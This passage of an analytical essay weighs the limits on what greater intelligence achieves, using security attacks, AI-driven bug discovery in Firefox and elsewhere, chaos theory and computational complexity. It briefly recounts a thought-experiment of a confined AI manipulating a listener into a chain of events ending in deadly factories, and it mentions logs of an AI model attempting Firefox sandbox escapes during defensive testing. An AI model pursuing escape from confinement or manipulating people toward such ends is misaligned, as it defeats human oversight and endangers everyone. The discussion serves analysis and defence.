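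*Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring what better thinking adds. The team trained a neural network to predict a simulator's results and used its predictions to propose new designs. They then checked the proposals in the real simulator and trained the network on the results. Within hours, this method found better designs than direct optimisation had reached in five days on the same task. The improvement came largely from learning the domain's regularities, which in the best-of-N model means better draws as well as more of them. This is a return to better search, though part of the speed came from faster hardware.

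Krenn and colleagues expect their approach to work wherever there is an enormous space of designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clear measure of success. Thompson didn't need a simulator because he could test a circuit in five seconds and a bad one did no harm. Many of the situations in the argument from rich domains allow neither reliable simulation nor quick, harmless tests. A general can't fight the same battle 250,000 times or reliably simulate what the enemy will do, so he would have to find the unexpected option with very few trials.

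## What security attackers have found in systems thought closed

Computer security is a good test of the argument from rich domains because someone who wants to break into a computer can usually buy the same model and experiment on it for years. Engineers decide what a system's users can do and have strong reasons to get those limits right, while attackers look for something else the system will let them do. Each successful attack shows that a supposed limit was wrong. The published record is lopsided, though, because researchers announce the attacks that work and seldom write up months of finding nothing.

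### Computers as physical objects

A computer's design is meant to limit what information software can access. But computing takes time, uses power, and gives off heat and radio waves. Any of these can become a side channel, a physical by-product of computing that reveals information the design was meant to hide.

During the Second World War, an engineer at Bell Telephone noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory spiked each time an American military cipher machine encrypted a letter. The spikes revealed the message. The army doubted that this mattered outside a laboratory, so the Bell engineers recorded signals for an hour from about 80 feet away from one of its cipher rooms in New York and recovered three-quarters of the text. Operators could run the machine with one-time tapes, a method that Claude Shannon later proved unbreakable if the key is random, secret and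 never reused. His proof is correct, but it covers only attacks on the encrypted text, not attacks that use the machine's voltage spikes.

Later side channels worked entirely through software. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor throws the results away, and according to the chip's official description nothing has happened. But the discarded work changes which data sits in the processor's fastest memory, and another program can detect the change by timing its own work. Chips had made such guesses since the 1990s. Several teams independently discovered in 2017 that attackers could read secrets this way, and the attacks, named Spectre and Meltdown, became public in January 2018.

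In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported that repeatedly reading one row of cells in a memory chip can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip the bits stored there. They saw this in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A program could therefore alter data it had no permission to access, using only reads it was allowed to make. Within a year, researchers at Google had used the effect to take full control of a computer. Manufacturers added defences, but in 2021 another team used an automated search to find read patterns that flipped bits in all 40 of the newer modules it tested.

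These cases are better evidence for high returns than Thompson's tone detector, because taking over a computer is worth a great deal to an attacker. They also show how long a valuable option can go unnoticed. Thousands of experts studied processors for two decades before anyone published Spectre. However, people found these attacks using physics that engineers already knew, so the attacks aren't evidence about strategies that humans couldn't find.

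*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a case in the other direction, where software affects the power supply. A customer rents graphics processors (GPUs) in a data centre and runs only permitted programs. A GPU draws more power when it works harder, so a program that alternates between heavy and light work makes the power draw rise and fall. On six models of GPU, the researchers measured swings of 103 to 248 watts at rates of 1,500 to 6,000 times a second, whereas household loads such as air conditioners vary only a few times a second. Routine monitoring would hardly detect the swings, because the usual tool for a whole rack of computers takes one reading a second. The swings also worked as a side channel, through which a nearby aerial picked up a 50-bit test message without an error.

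Ji and colleagues then tried the attack on a small laboratory grid, with six GPUs and a total demand of about 8 kilowatts. The computers' power supplies absorbed most of the fast fluctuation, but the backup power unit turned some of it into slower distortion of the current.

The alarming results in *Bit2Watt* come from simulations. In a simulated 1-megawatt local grid that got 90 per cent of its power from solar panels and similar sources, 1,000 GPUs made the system unstable. In a simulated European transmission network, a disturbance amounting to 2 per cent of the load set off a cascade that cut off about 81 per cent of the load. For the local grid, the paper assumes that all the GPUs switch in perfect step, which it calls the worst case. Its formula also lets the GPUs' combined demand fall to minus 150 kilowatts in every cycle, which would mean they were feeding power back, and GPUs can't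 do that. *Bit2Watt* is good evidence that customers have an option the data centre's designers didn't plan for, but it is therefore much weaker evidence that the option is of any use to an attacker.

### Proofs that hold only in a model

Instead of listing the actions they can think of, engineers can sometimes use a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification, as *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) describes. Within a mathematical model of the system, such a proof rules out a whole class of outcomes without anyone having to imagine them, which seems to turn a rich domain into a poor one. An attacker can still use whatever the model leaves out.

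WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks for over a decade, opens each connection with a four-message handshake that gives the device and the network a fresh key. In 2005 researchers published a proof that the handshake keeps this key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that someone within radio range could still read some of the traffic. Their attack made a device install the same key twice, which reset a counter that must never repeat while a key is in use. The attacker never learned the key, so the proof still held, but it didn't cover when a device should install the key. Manufacturers fixed the problem with a software update, and in 2020 another group proved the repaired standard secure in a more detailed model that includes key installation.

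Researchers have broken even commercial systems for quantum key distribution, whose security rests on quantum mechanics, by exploiting their detectors. In this method, two people build up a shared key by sending single particles of light, and an eavesdropper who measures the particles disturbs them and causes detectable errors. The early security proofs assumed that the receiver's detectors respond to single particles as specified, but strong light changes how real detectors behave. In 2010 Lars Lydersen, Vadim Makarov and colleagues showed that an eavesdropper could use bright light to control the detectors in two commercial systems and learn the whole key without causing those errors. Two years later, physicists proposed a version of the method whose proof assumes nothing about the detectors, so no attack on them can break it, though the proof still makes assumptions about the light sources.

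Each repair permanently removed a class of attacks, so cleverness helps defenders too. But nobody has a complete list of the physical facts that a model omits, so a proof can't establish that a real system is a poor domain.

Such proofs are becoming much easier to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude models proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. These proofs cover the compiled code that a processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler, the program that translates human-written code into machine instructions. They still depend on the hardware meeting its specification, which it fails to do when accessing some memory cells flips bits in neighbouring ones.

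### Mozilla's claim that the defects are finite

In April 2026 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, released a version with fixes for 271 security flaws that a single AI model had found. The model was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An older Claude model had led to 22 such fixes two versions before. In 2025, a single flaw of this kind in such a well-defended program would have been an emergency. Yet Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* draws a hopeful conclusion: "The defects are finite", and it is becoming possible to find every one. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about it.)

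Mozilla rejects the prediction that future models will unearth flaws that defy human understanding, and it gives two reasons. First, its engineers had seen the model find no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Second, engineers build Firefox in modules so that they can reason about whether each part is correct, so the browser is complex but "not arbitrarily complex". Mozilla's engineers had also seen no category of flaw that people can find and the model can't. If machines can cheaply find everything that people can, an attacker no longer gains by spending months on one flaw that the defenders' tools had missed.

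The appeal to modules is a good one. Modules restrict how the parts of a program affect each other, and Thompson's baffling circuit had no such restrictions. Engineers who use modules are deliberately making the domain less rich. Mozilla has direct evidence that this works. Security researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox, which confines the code of each website, by tampering with certain shared objects in the more privileged part of the browser. Mozilla stopped fixing these escapes one at a time and locked the objects by default. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes logs of the AI making many attempts to escape this way, all of which the redesign blocked.

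The claim about elite researchers is harder to assess. If experts can understand a flaw from a finished report, it wasn't strongly uncontainable, but that doesn't show they would have found it. One of the flaws had been in Firefox for 15 years and another for 20, while people were paid to look for such flaws. Finding 271 flaws that a few rare experts might each have found with enough time is a large return to better or cheaper search, even if nothing about the flaws is new.

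Mozilla's method may also have favoured familiar kinds of flaw. Its system asks the model to find a bug in a particular piece of code and build a test that demonstrates it. Mozilla then identifies serious flaws mainly by recognised crash symptoms, such as a program using memory it has already released, so it might not recognise an exotic flaw that produced none of these symptoms. The bias isn't complete, since one published example depended on reasoning about which inputs the browser should trust.

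Any program has a finite number of defects, but that number can be larger than we are used to, as Yudkowsky said of the limits on inference from data. Attackers also combine flaws. Mozilla explains that one serious flaw usually isn't enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker has to get through several layers of defence. A set of 271 flaws contains 36,585 pairs. Most are useless, but a list of single flaws doesn't show which ones work together. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five multi-step attacks that an unreleased model helped to find in widely used browsers and operating systems.

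Mozilla's list also covers only Mozilla's own code. In January 2018, Mozilla had to make Firefox's clocks less precise because web pages could use precise timing to exploit Spectre. The flaw was in the processor, so even a complete search of the browser's code under the assumptions of 2017 would have missed it. Mozilla could therefore have a correct list of the defects in Firefox's code and still not know all the ways to attack a computer that runs it.

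Mozilla cautions in a footnote that as AI writes more of the code, programs may begin to surpass human comprehension, and the complexity of their flaws could grow as fast as the ability to find them, or faster. It says critical software must remain comprehensible. The claim that the defects can be found therefore depends on how people choose to build software, and those choices could make a fairly poor domain richer.

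### More flaws, or more kinds of flaw?

If the stock of flaws is running out, discoveries should eventually fall. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. In May it wrote that it hadn't yet found them all. Firefox 158, released on 13 October, fixed 77 flaws (eSecurity Planet, *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes*, 2026), and Firefox 159 fixed 167 two weeks later (Arghire, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

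The later flaws appear to be about as serious as the earlier ones. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists 108 of the 167 as high severity, or 65 per cent, against 66 per cent of the 271 in April. But comparisons over time are rough. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Firefox moved to faster releases in September and now publishes a separate notice for each internally found memory flaw instead of grouping them. They also warn that such counts alone are an unreliable measure of security. Some of the October flaws may also be in new code, or may have needed a better model to find.

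The surge in disclosed flaws extends well beyond Firefox. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the standard public catalogue of software flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. CVE.ICU counted 97,664 as of the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI-assisted search. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July monthly update.

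This surge doesn't show that AI is finding new kinds of flaw, because a larger search can turn up many more flaws of kinds already known. beSpacific's *Security researchers use Anthropic’s Mythos AI model to crack Apple’s macOS* (2026) quotes researchers at the security firm Calif, who used Mythos to break into macOS, as writing that memory corruption "remains the most common vulnerability class everywhere". Programmers have known about memory corruption for decades. In the best-of-N model, most of the surge looks like more draws from a familiar distribution.

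The surge doesn't refute Mozilla's view that the stock of flaws is finite, either. Easier searching would produce a burst of discoveries whether the stock was finite or endless, but if it was finite, discoveries would later decline. Hendrix and Faler cite a report that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, sees signs that the flood of AI-prompted fixes has peaked. A lasting decline would favour Mozilla's view, provided that people kept searching as hard and new code didn't keep refilling the stock.

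Familiar flaws can still be valuable to attackers. Cornelißen reports that the share of catalogued flaws that attackers use has stayed at about 1.4 per cent. If so, the number in use has roughly doubled along with the total, from around 670 to 1,400. The flaws AI finds may also be more useful to attackers than average. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that Google found these flaws more often let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's computer. AI may be better at finding serious flaws, or people may point it at software where serious flaws are common.

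### Rules that nobody wrote down

Logic bugs are an old class, but they come closest to being a new one because machines used to miss them. Hellerstein separates rules that every program should follow, such as never using memory it has released, from rules specific to one program, such as letting each voter vote only once. Standard tools can check the first kind in any program, and breaking such a rule often causes a crash. A program that counts someone's vote twice keeps running normally, so a tool can't detect the error without that rule.

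Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) tested four ways of using AI to find logic bugs. The researchers took 21 that others had disclosed since 2016 and gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty code, sometimes with a statement of the rule it broke. Pogorelec (2026) reports the results in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
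|---|---|---|
| An AI agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| The AI tries to argue informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| The AI guides a tool that analyses possible paths through the program | 0 | 2 confirmed |
| The AI helps to bombard the program with varied inputs | 0 | 1 |

When given the rule, the AI found nearly everything by reading and reasoning, so much of the difficulty lay in working out what the program was supposed to do. The two methods that rely most on mechanical search did badly even with the rule, which fits the earlier point that the quality of candidates can matter more than their number.

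Better models also found more bugs with the same method. When the models reviewed code without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. This comes close to directly measuring the returns to better thinking, although newer models also know more, and the maximum score is 21. Because all 21 bugs were already known, the test also can't reveal kinds of flaws that people can't find.

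In a separate round, the researchers found undisclosed logic bugs in macOS and in Caliptra, an open design for the security core of a chip. They also found them in two programs meant to keep other software safe: the eBPF verifier, which checks whether small programs may run inside the core of Linux, and the compiler for the programming language Rust, which rejects many memory errors before a program can run. Mozilla has rewritten parts of Firefox in Rust to eliminate such errors, and that protection depends on the compiler enforcing Rust's rules correctly.

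## Chaos as a limit on what intelligence can achieve

A planner whose steps fail independently can plan about ten times as far ahead if it cuts its error rate to a tenth. In a chaotic system, the same improvement extends how far ahead it can plan by only a fixed amount of time, because small errors grow exponentially. Some critics of the idea that superintelligence would be practically all-powerful think this limits certain abilities, however intelligent the agent is.

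### The horizon formula

Suppose two copies of a system start in almost the same state, a small distance δ apart. If the system is chaotic, the distance grows on average like δe^(λt), where t is time and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast nearby states separate. (The growth stops once the copies differ as much as two states picked at random.)

Now let δ be the error in measuring the present state, and Δ the largest error a forecaster can tolerate. The forecast becomes useless at the time T when δe^(λT) = Δ. Taking logarithms gives the predictability horizon:

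T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Measuring a thousand times more precisely then adds (ln 1,000)/0.35, or about twenty, days to the forecast. To gain another twenty days, the forecaster needs measurements a million times more precise than the original ones.

Better thinking affects the prediction horizon only indirectly. A clever forecaster may estimate the present state more accurately from the same instruments, or correct mistakes in the equations. After that, the horizon depends on the instruments and on λ, which is a property of the system, so even an infinitely fast thinker would need better instruments to predict further ahead.

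Whether the prediction horizon matters depends on how far ahead the agent has to plan. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow by a factor of e roughly every five million years. The solar system is therefore chaotic, but the errors grow too slowly to matter for planning a mission to Mars.

### Two weeks of weather

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described two kinds of unpredictability that people often confuse. The three equations in his 1963 paper obey the formula above, so a forecaster who measures precisely enough can predict as far ahead as he likes. But in 1969 Lorenz proposed that in some fluids with motion on many scales, two nearly identical states become as different as two random ones within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

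Palmer (2024) explains why with a simple series in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Errors grow faster in clouds than in storms, and faster still in the small eddies inside clouds. Suppose a computer model forecasts storms well for seven days, and its main flaw is that it treats the air inside each box of its grid as uniform. Halving the size of the boxes confines this flaw to smaller scales. But if errors grow twice as fast each time the scale is halved, the first halving adds only three and a half days. Each later halving adds half as much as the one before, so the tenth adds about ten minutes. The total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), which never exceeds 14 days.

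Under ordinary chaos, a forecaster can always gain a little more from further improvements, whereas Lorenz's 1969 result would set a limit that no improvement could pass. When Palmer wrote, however, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion have such a limit.

The usual estimate of the limit on weather prediction is two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this estimate to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. One participant in the debate, quoted in *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, saw "no reason that it is a fixed number". In more recent simulations, the limit is about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

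Forecasters haven't reached that regime yet. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig) cites an estimate that fast-growing small-scale errors will dominate only once errors in the starting state fall to about a tenth of their present size. Until then, better measurements should keep adding days to the forecast range at roughly the logarithmic rate.

### Is the horizon longer than we think?

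Vonich and Hakim tested whether weather could be predicted further ahead using GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on decades of past weather. They took 732 starting times in 2020 and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to bring GraphCast's forecast closer to the weather that actually followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they adjusted the starting conditions to fit 32 days of weather, and those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a standard measure. Vonich and Hakim concluded that the most natural explanation was that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are predictable for at least a month.

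Nobody can use this method to make a real forecast, because it requires knowing the weather that the forecast is supposed to predict. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. The same adjusted starting conditions reduced the error at four days by 62 per cent in GraphCast but by only 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather, a different machine-learned model.

Their next study makes this worry more serious. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, left the starting conditions alone and made small corrections to GraphCast itself, with a separate set for each of 36 dates. This cut the error over ten days by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent they got by adjusting the starting conditions. Two different corrections fit the same weather about equally well, so we can't tell from a good fit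 which error was real. Vonich and Hakim are now less sure that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit, and they ask where meaningful fitting ends and overfitting begins.

Machine-learned models are also a poor test of Lorenz's limit because they mostly lack the mechanism behind it. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that these models are chaotic, but that tiny errors in them grow no faster than larger ones. They blame the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. Pangu-Weather has versions that step forward by one to 24 hours at a time. In the one-hour version, tiny errors grew much faster, and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. A model that ignores small, fast motions can therefore forecast large-scale weather better, but its success doesn't show that those motions are unimportant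 in the real atmosphere. Selz and Craig did see fast error growth in some other models, but it came from numerical noise and in some cases depended on the type of processor.

Two weeks is a reasonable estimate of how far ahead a particular day's weather can be forecast, but it isn't a firm limit. Even if the true limit is a month, nobody knows how to find the right starting conditions in advance.

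### Heninger's pinball machine

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson apply chaos to superintelligence in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), an essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. They describe two ways in which humans could already be close to the best possible performance at a task. The task may be so easy that people do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. They accept that many tasks fit neither description, but claim that chaos lets us prove that some belong to the second group.

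Such a proof would be valuable because we normally can't bound what a smarter agent will do without knowing its options. With chaos we don't need to know them, because if the agent can't measure the present state precisely enough, no method of calculation will give it a reliable forecast.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyzes a frictionless ball bouncing between three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the others. The player wants to keep the ball between the discs for as long as possible.

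Suppose the ball is a tiny distance d off its intended path. Because the disc is curved, the surface where the ball hits is tilted by at least d/R relative to the surface at the intended point. Reflection doubles this angle, so by the time the ball has crossed the 5 cm to the next disc, it is at least 2Ld/R, or 5d, off course. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five, and twelve bounces multiply it by about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, grows to 2.4 cm, so a ball that should have struck the centre of a disc may miss it completely.

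The horizon formula gives about three bounces of prediction for a camera that locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre. Locating it to atomic precision, which is a million times finer, adds fewer than nine bounces. Heninger thinks a superintelligence might predict better than we can at eight bounces by designing better cameras or more precise machines, but that no intelligence could predict more than twelve.

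However, people become very good at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and return it safely, which keeps it away from the chaotic parts of the board. He thinks this supports his view, since the players improve only where the motion is predictable.

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of Heninger's *You can't predict a game of pinball* think his example refutes him. One points out that the highest achievable score can't be inferred from the number of predictable bounces. Another quotes the writer Gwern, who says that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, until fatigue stops them. The commenters are right, because the professionals Heninger himself mentions are a counterexample to his claim that without prediction "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well". His limit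 does hold for the narrower goal he analysed, which is to keep the ball bouncing among the discs for a long time after a single launch, without further help.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if the general argument worked, because chaos is common and planning requires prediction, it would also show that humans can't plan. Since we do plan, the critic has to claim that people have already found nearly all the regularities in the world. Nobody has shown this, and it would be hard to reconcile with the progress people still expect to make. But the reply doesn't show that many valuable regularities are left, so premise 3 still needs its own evidence.

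### Steering instead of predicting

A farmer can't know whether it will rain on a given day three months from now, but she can plant a crop that survives both wet and dry summers. Many good plans are robust in this way. An agent can also choose to predict something easier. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a weather model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere. At five to six weeks, it beat the leading physics-based forecasting system on several measures. Heninger and Johnson accept that we can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system and that a superintelligence might do it better, but they add that in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

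An agent that can correct its course needs even less foresight. Suppose a machine could measure Heninger's ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it back onto its path after every bounce. The error would grow to about half a millimetre before each correction and then shrink again. The machine could keep the ball among the discs indefinitely, though it could predict at most about three bounces ahead.

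In some systems the nudges can be very small. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to turn chaotic motion into a regular cycle by slightly adjusting one setting of the system. Chaotic motion typically passes close to a great many cycles but never settles into one, because each is unstable and small deviations from it grow. The controller picks a cycle and waits until the system comes near it. It then changes the setting just enough to move the system towards the cycle, and repeats this on each pass. The adjustments stay small because the controller acts before the system has drifted far. The method doesn't require the system's equations, because the necessary information can be estimated from past measurements. Within a year, experimenters had used it on a real chaotic system and switched the system between two cycles at will.

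Chaos can help an agent as well as hinder it, because a small push can eventually have a large effect, but the agent has to know which push to make. If small differences in the weather double every two days, a push grows about a thousandfold in twenty days, and so does any error in measuring the starting state. An agent whose measurement error is as large as its push will change the weather twenty days later without knowing how.

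Steering the weather is still mostly an idea. In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun proposed testing it by treating one simulation as the real atmosphere and using many slightly different forecasts to find small pushes that would steer it. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) reports that Miyoshi and Sun could exploit chaos this way, but that no published study was known to have applied their method to a realistic simulation of the atmosphere.

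Successful control also isn't always a return to intelligence. A commenter on the pinball post notes that speed, good prediction and strong interventions can substitute for one another. He points out that the hot plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, yet fairly simple control systems can hold it in place because they react so quickly. He also cites a robot hand, built by the Ishikawa laboratory in Japan, that wins at rock-paper-scissors by watching the opponent's hand with a high-speed camera, so it doesn't need any theory of what people tend to choose. An agent in a chaotic domain may gain more from faster sensors and motors than from better thinking.

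### When steering fails

According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), an agent can control a chaotic system only if it can influence the same kind of thing that the chaos amplifies, and does so before the error grows too large.

The horizon formula makes the second condition precise. If Δ now stands for the largest error that the agent's next push can undo, T is the longest the agent can safely wait between corrections. As before, better measurements lengthen this time only logarithmically. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, found a partial solution for systems that move too fast for the controller. They calculate each push one or more cycles before it is due. This gives the controller time to act but also gives errors more time to grow.

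The human brain may fail both conditions. Parts of it can behave chaotically, and during an epileptic seizure its activity becomes unpredictable within seconds. If the brain amplifies atomic-scale randomness, anyone trying to control it would have to make corrections at that scale inside the person's head. AI Impacts concludes that nobody can completely predict or control a brain, but acknowledges that the evidence for amplification all the way from atoms to behavior is incomplete.

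This is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence could control a person like a puppet, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could manipulate people in ordinary ways. A fraudster only needs a signature, and he can send the same letter to a thousand people without predicting which of them will reply.

Chaos is most damaging to plans that an agent can't adjust after starting them. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story in which a confined AI says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events, too complicated for any human to follow, that ends with tiny factories that can kill everyone. Such a plan would require impossibly precise predictions about many people. An AI that could keep talking to its listener wouldn't need such precise predictions, because it could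 choose each sentence based on his response to the last.

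## Computational complexity and irreducibility as limits

An agent that measures the world perfectly may still be unable to work out what follows from its measurements, because the calculation takes too long. Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the size of the problem, n. Looking for one name in a list of n names takes about n steps, and comparing every name with every other takes about n². Trying every combination of an inventor's n components takes 2^n steps. Trying every order of n items takes n!, which is n × (n − 1) × … × 1.

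| Steps needed | Largest n with 10^12 steps | Largest n with 10^18 steps |
|---|---|---|
| n | 10^12 | 10^18 |
| n² | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| n³ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2^n | 39 | 59 |
| n! | 14 | 19 |

If solving a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a million times more computing raises the largest solvable n by only about 20. If most important problems scale this way, a machine that thinks a million times faster than we do will solve problems only slightly larger than the ones we can solve.

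The technologist Ramez Naam has used this argument against an intelligence explosion. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence x takes effort x². A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is only 70 per cent of its own level. Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the machine could copy itself and get 100 per cent. He also reconstructs the general argument: most tasks are computationally hard, and hard problems can be solved only when they are small, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than other agents can. On this view, solving them brings only slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long run. Branwen thinks every step is questionable or false.

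### What NP-hardness means

NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a sudoku, which is slow to solve but takes seconds to check. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a quick algorithm for it would give a quick algorithm for every problem in NP.

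NP-hardness therefore shows that a problem takes more than polynomial time only if P and NP are different, which nobody had publicly proved by late November 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he put his confidence that they differ at 96 per cent. Even if he is right, NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases of a problem and usually the exact best answer, so we can't infer from it how long an ordinary case takes or how good an answer we can get in a short time.

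### The travelling salesman in practice

Naam's examples include the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through n cities. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, the problem is NP-hard, and the best algorithms with a guarantee still take roughly 2^n steps.

In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson found the shortest tour of 49 American cities. By 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues had found the shortest tour of 85,900 points that a laser had to visit on a computer chip, and proved that no shorter one exists. This took about 136 years of processor time across many machines. If each extra city had doubled the work, the larger problem would have needed 2^85,851 times as much computation as the 1954 one, which no improvement in hardware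 could supply.

The program first solved an easier version of the problem that allows fractions of a journey between two points. It then added a rule that every real tour obeys but the fractional answer broke, solved the problem again, and repeated the process. Each rule eliminated a huge number of impossible answers at once, so little was left to search and the program didn't have to compare tours one by one. This illustrates Gwern's reply about worst cases, because real maps have regularities that the hardest conceivable maps may lack.

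Approximate answers are easier still. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that, by 2007, was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. The route is about 7.5 million kilometres long, so a perfect planner could shorten it by at most about 3,600 kilometres. Returns to intelligence are low for this problem mainly because people have already come so close to the best answer, rather than because of the 2^n scaling.

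Approximation also has limits. Suppose we want to divide a group of people into two rooms so as to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. A method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best division does. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture implies that even a slightly better guarantee is NP-hard to achieve for many such problems. This limit again concerns the worst cases, and most real groups should be easier to divide.

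The fact that typical cases are easy doesn't help when someone deliberately picks hard ones, as cryptographers do. Gwern advises changing the problem in such cases. The American National Security Agency has often read encrypted messages without breaking the mathematics, by intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables or stealing keys. A warehouse robot that sees badly can follow lines painted on the floor. These tricks depend on features of the real world, so an agent confined to a logical game can't use them.

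### When a small advantage is enough

Gwern also denies that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second and take the whole prize. Suppose a shipping company spends $100 million a year and earns $103 million. If better planning cuts its costs by 1 per cent, its profit rises by a third. (Closing a gap of 0.0474 per cent would raise it by less than 2 per cent.)

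Repetition makes small advantages more reliable. A player who wins 55 per cent of games will win a best-of-101 match about 84 per cent of the time and a best-of-1,001 match about 99.9 per cent of the time. Advantages also multiply when success depends on many stages, so an agent that is 10 per cent better at each of ten stages does about 2.6 times as well overall.

This seems right about contests, but returns then depend on the rivals as well as the problem. The company's advantage shrinks once its competitors buy the same software. The outcome of a one-off battle may also depend more on luck or numbers than on slightly better planning.

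Gwern's comparison of brains is less convincing. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a human 86 billion, and he argues that humans transformed the planet even though each additional neuron probably added less benefit than the one before. But a 113-fold increase is large, and people also owe much of their success to knowledge passed on by earlier generations.

### Processes with no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed a limit that applies even when there is nothing to search. He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result with much less work than running it step by step. His 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* illustrates the idea with programs that colour a row of cells black or white and repeatedly derive a new row from the last.

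Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. If the first row has a single black cell, we can find the colour of any cell in the billionth row by comparing two binary numbers of about 30 digits, without working out the rows in between. Rule 30 is almost as simple. If a cell's left neighbour was white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour was black. If the left neighbour was black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbour were both white. The result looks random, and Wolfram believes there is no similar shortcut for computing it. In 2019 he offered $10,000 for an answer to one version of the question.

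Irreducible processes exist. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that some calculations can't be done in much less time than a known method takes. But we rarely have a proof that a particular process is irreducible, so Wolfram's view that irreducibility is common in nature remains a conjecture.

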